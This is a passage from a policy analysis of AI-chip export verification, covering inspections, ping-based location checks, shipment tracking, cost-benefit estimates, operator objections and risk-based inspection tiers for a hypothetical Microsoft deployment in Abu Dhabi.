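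If an alarm persists, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a video walkthrough in which an auditor tells the staff which rack to walk to, which server to open and what code to hold up to the camera. This can quickly clear up an innocent mistake, but an operator might fake the video, so a serious alarm needs a visit.

Under the proposed procedure, the company would upload a rack map, an inventory, shipping logs and the names of the inspectors' escorts before a visit. Requesting these the week before would reveal that an inspection was coming, so Microsoft should keep the documents on file with the verifier and keep them current. The inspectors would then photograph what they find and write a report, which BIS can use when deciding whether to renew a license.

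### Shipping, storage and sites without internet

The alleged Super Micro scheme took advantage of the stage between the factory and installation, when chips in crates can't answer a challenge.

Paperwork covers some of the gap. Avellar and Grunewald would trace a random sample of chips through invoices, air waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse receiving logs, though they warn that smugglers can forge documents. Hidden trackers are harder to forge. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) quotes a Reuters report that US authorities had secretly put trackers in shipments they considered likely to be diverted. But a tracker shows only where the box is, so a smuggler who finds it can leave it in a legitimate warehouse and move the chips elsewhere.

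A license could also limit how many chips are unverified at once. If BIS released the 100,000 chips in ten batches, and held each batch until the verifier had confirmed that the previous one was in Abu Dhabi, no more than 10,000 could disappear before the verifier noticed. At 30 days per batch, though, the last chips would leave about nine months after the first. That delay might be acceptable for an unknown company, but Microsoft would strongly object to it.

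Spare chips stored in crates create a smaller version of the same problem. The operator can reduce it by rotating the spares through working servers so that each one responds to a check every few months.

Some government customers keep their data centers off the internet. If they allow one private line, it can run to a landmark server elsewhere in the country and carry only challenges and signed replies. If they allow none, an inspector could bring in a small landmark server, plug it into the hall's internal network, challenge every chip and take the server away. Signing would then take up nearly all of the reply time, so even a slow chip should answer within the 15.8 ms that rules out a location in China. The inspector would have to keep the server in sight throughout the visit.

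Sending the random numbers in on a storage device and bringing the signed replies out the same way would be cheaper, but it would show only that the operator has access to working chips, not where they are. A courier's trip takes hours, so the chips could have signed the replies anywhere. For such a site, most of the evidence of the chips' location has to come from inspections.

### How two 2026 studies rank the methods

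CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, judges ways of checking a chip's location by their verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It covers physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory management tools, and geolocation by satellite, by network or by ping. Feldgoise said in an interview for Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) that only physical inspections and ping-based checks met all four criteria. The others fell short on security, and some on verifiability or accuracy as well. IAPS says satellite positioning, for example, can be accurate to about three meters, but that someone can fake the signal for as little as $200.

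The verdict on inventory tools is the most relevant to operator custody, which relies on them to count chips.

Avellar and Grunewald's analysis is broader because it also covers who the customers are and what they use the chips for. The table shows their ratings beside CSET's verdicts.

| Method | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Access needed (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
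|---|---|---|---|
| Export documents | Low | Not invasive | Not reviewed |
| On-site inspections | High | Invasive | Yes |
| Video from fixed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | No |
| Video walkthroughs | Medium | Relatively invasive | No |
| Random requests to return chips | High | Relatively invasive | No |
| Ping-based checks | High | Not invasive | Yes |
| Stricter customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Not reviewed |
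| Audits of customer checks | Medium | Not invasive | Not reviewed |
| Comparing stated use with line of business | Low | Not invasive | Not reviewed |
| Audits of computing sold to each customer | Medium | Relatively invasive | Not reviewed |

A method rated "high" is hard to evade for three kinds of adversary: well-funded buyers linked to a state, companies hiding behind intermediaries, and brokers set up to smuggle. A sophisticated actor can evade a "medium" method, and a moderately funded one can defeat a "low" method alone. Avellar and Grunewald based these ratings on their own judgment, not tests.

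None of the three adversaries is a trusted operator that turns corrupt, which is the case that matters most under operator custody. A corrupt operator employs the guards that a broker would have to get past. The "high" rating for on-site inspections also seems too favorable after the Super Micro case, unless inspectors turn the servers on.

The two studies disagree about random requests to return chips, which CSET calls mail-in inspections. I expect the deadline to be the weak point. Allowing 24 to 48 hours is probably too long in Southeast Asia, because a courier could fly a chip from Shenzhen to Singapore well within that time. A shorter deadline would help, as would requiring the chip to send a signed reply as soon as the request is made.

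Only inspections and ping-based checks passed CSET's test, so CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. According to Tavenner, inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario. A companion CSET analysis concludes that the best approach is probably a ping-based system with a small number of inspections. Chips found per dollar is a narrow measure, though, because an inspector can also find undeclared chips or notice if Khazna's technicians have keys to Microsoft's racks.

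Despite this result, CSET warns in its summary that location checks have "significant shortcomings" that have received too little attention and limit their net value. Feldgoise told Tavenner that nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter. CSET therefore recommends starting with a trial period in which each responsible company chooses its own method, though only two qualify so far. BIS could then require whichever works best or leave the choice open.

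### The published cost estimates

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of ping-based checks at under $1 million for firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. They credit both figures to Brass and Aarne, whose 2024 IAPS paper gives a lower main estimate of less than $1 million to set up the whole system and maintain it for several years.

A footnote in the IAPS paper gives "extremely tentative" costs of $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to maintain it. For 48 servers, in line with the paper's estimate of several dozen at most, setup would cost $72,000 to $144,000 and upkeep $96,000 to $312,000 a year. Even at the highest rate, $2.5 million a year would cover upkeep for about 385 servers, and $12.5 million would cover more than 1,900.

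The higher range therefore implies either a much denser network or a budget that includes staff, security and software. A dense network is conceivable. The later IAPS design cites a 2024 experiment that used 450 landmarks to locate computers in the United States to within roughly 100 km, but telling Abu Dhabi from China takes only a handful of landmarks.

CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial", which is more cautious than the 2024 IAPS paper's description of the system as "relatively cheap". CSET's wording fits a cost of several million dollars a year better than one of a few hundred thousand.

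The firmware is probably the smaller problem. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that Nvidia would only need to issue an update. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Fleet Intelligence is free, so operators might not have to pay for software either. If BIS had to pay the full $12.5 million, that would be about 2.8% of the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for it in fiscal year 2027.

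### When would the checks pay for themselves?

At $12.5 million a year, the checks would cost $125 per chip a year if they covered only the 100,000 chips in Abu Dhabi, and $12.50 if they covered a million chips worldwide. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. For a $40,000 chip, $125 is about 0.3% of the price.

Now suppose that the danger is a diversion of 10,000 chips, worth $400 million in total. The checks cover their cost if they reduce the yearly chance of that diversion by:

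$12.5 million / $400 million = 0.031, or about 3.1 percentage points

If the chance without checks were 10% a year, for example, they would have to bring it down to about 6.9%. The cheaper estimates need much less:

| Yearly cost | Per chip, 100,000 chips | Per chip, a million chips | Fall in yearly chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $312,000 | $3.12 | $0.31 | 0.08 points |
| $2.5 million | $25 | $2.50 | 0.63 points |
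| $12.5 million | $125 | $12.50 | 3.1 points |

These figures leave out inspections and false alarms. As a rough guess, four inspections a year at $50,000 each would cost $200,000. If 100 chips a month raised alarms that the verifier couldn't settle remotely, and each required $500 of staff time, that would add $600,000 a year. The total of $800,000 is $8 per chip at a site with 100,000 chips, or about 6% of the $125 figure and 64% of the $12.50 figure.

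The $400 million is also a questionable measure of harm. The smuggler has usually paid for the chips, so nobody necessarily loses that money in a diversion. The loss to the United States is strategic, because a rival gets computing power that the export rules were meant to deny it. That could be worth far more than $400 million, or far less if the rival could easily have rented the same power elsewhere. The calculation also holds only if a smuggler who gives up on Abu Dhabi doesn't get the chips from another site.

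The cost looks easier to justify when compared with total chip smuggling. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. At $40,000 per chip, a worldwide system costing $12.5 million a year would pay for itself by stopping about 313 chips a year, or 0.14% of the yearly average. However, few of the smuggled chips are likely to have come from data centers run by companies like Microsoft, so the comparison mainly supports checking chips held by others.

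### Objections from operators and chipmakers

The chip industry's broadest objection is that the checks may not work. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association, Nvidia's trade body, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The H100 prototype is evidence that tracking is feasible, but the objection that it is untested still stands. Tech Policy Press argues that tracking at scale would take vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. Several dozen landmark servers aren't vast infrastructure, but cooperation is a real constraint because a host state could order local internet providers to block them.

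Any new connection to the chips could give attackers a way in. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* notes that an earlier draft of the Chip Security Act required the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms added no exploitable vulnerabilities, but did not say how to verify a chip's location if an attacker had compromised its protected environment. The Center for AI Safety replies that the checks would add no new hardware vulnerabilities, but that doesn't address the opening they need in the firewall. Operators could reduce the risk by sending all the checks through one locked-down gateway that accepts only a random number.

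The chip registry would also need protection because it would show which buildings held the most valuable hardware, though Iran found the data centers it attacked in the Gulf without one.

Operators also worry about what the checks would reveal. EconoTimes says that Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry (automatic reports on how the machines are running). Such telemetry might show how busy a cloud company's chips are, which would be useful to its competitors and to Nvidia when it sets prices. To count chips, the verifier needs only each chip's identity, firmware version and reply time, and a license could forbid it to collect anything else. It would still learn how many chips a company has and how often they fail, but BIS already keeps export filings confidential and could treat these figures the same way. Audits of how much computing each customer bought would expose far more, since they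 draw on billing records and usage logs.

The strongest objection from a company like Microsoft is that checking it is a waste of money. Suppose the yearly chance that it loses 10,000 chips to diversion is only 1%. Even perfect checks would then prevent an expected $4 million of diversion a year, well short of the system's $12.5 million cost. But most of that cost doesn't depend on how many operators the system covers. Once the landmark servers exist for other companies, adding Microsoft's hall costs perhaps the $800,000 for inspections and alarms, which is worth spending if the checks lower the chance of diversion by 0.2 percentage points. That is much easier to justify than the full $12.5 million, especially when the landlord's staff can get into the building.

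### The same checks for everyone, or more where the risk is higher?

Checks already vary by operator, because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement covers only foreign neoclouds. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after shipment to confirm the chips are still there. Avellar and Grunewald would limit on-site inspections to high-risk exports. They would start random return requests in a few places where diversion is likely, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

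Cutting back on remote checks would save little, because each additional chip costs so little to challenge. Uniform checks also produce better evidence. If 0.7% of chips fail to respond at most sites and 3% fail to respond at one, the verifier has a reason to visit that site, but it needs data from the other sites to know that 3% is unusual. Uniform checks also leave smugglers no exemption to exploit, and they are easier to defend to a host state that resents being singled out.

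Inspectors are scarce, so riskier sites should get more inspections. Suppose BIS can pay for 100 inspections a year at 50 sites. Two visits to each site would give a two-year-old neocloud in Johor the same scrutiny as Microsoft. BIS could instead visit each of the ten riskiest sites six times and the other 40 once, and every operator would still face at least one surprise visit a year.

Operator risk and host-state risk call for different precautions, so a single score would hide something useful. A site might fall into one of four groups:

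| | Lower host-state risk | Higher host-state risk |
|---|---|---|
| Established operator | Daily remote checks and one surprise inspection a year | The same, plus landmark servers outside the host state's reach and expiring operating licenses |
| New or little-known operator | Daily remote checks, chips released in batches and several inspections a year | All of these precautions, or no export |

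Whoever assigns the groups should consider whether an operator has a long record of accurate reports, owns the building and controls repairs, as well as its nationality. All three make an operator easier to trust, and an American company can lack them all. BIS should also be able to move a site into a stricter group after late reports, unexplained silences or a change of owner, even without proof that chips are missing.
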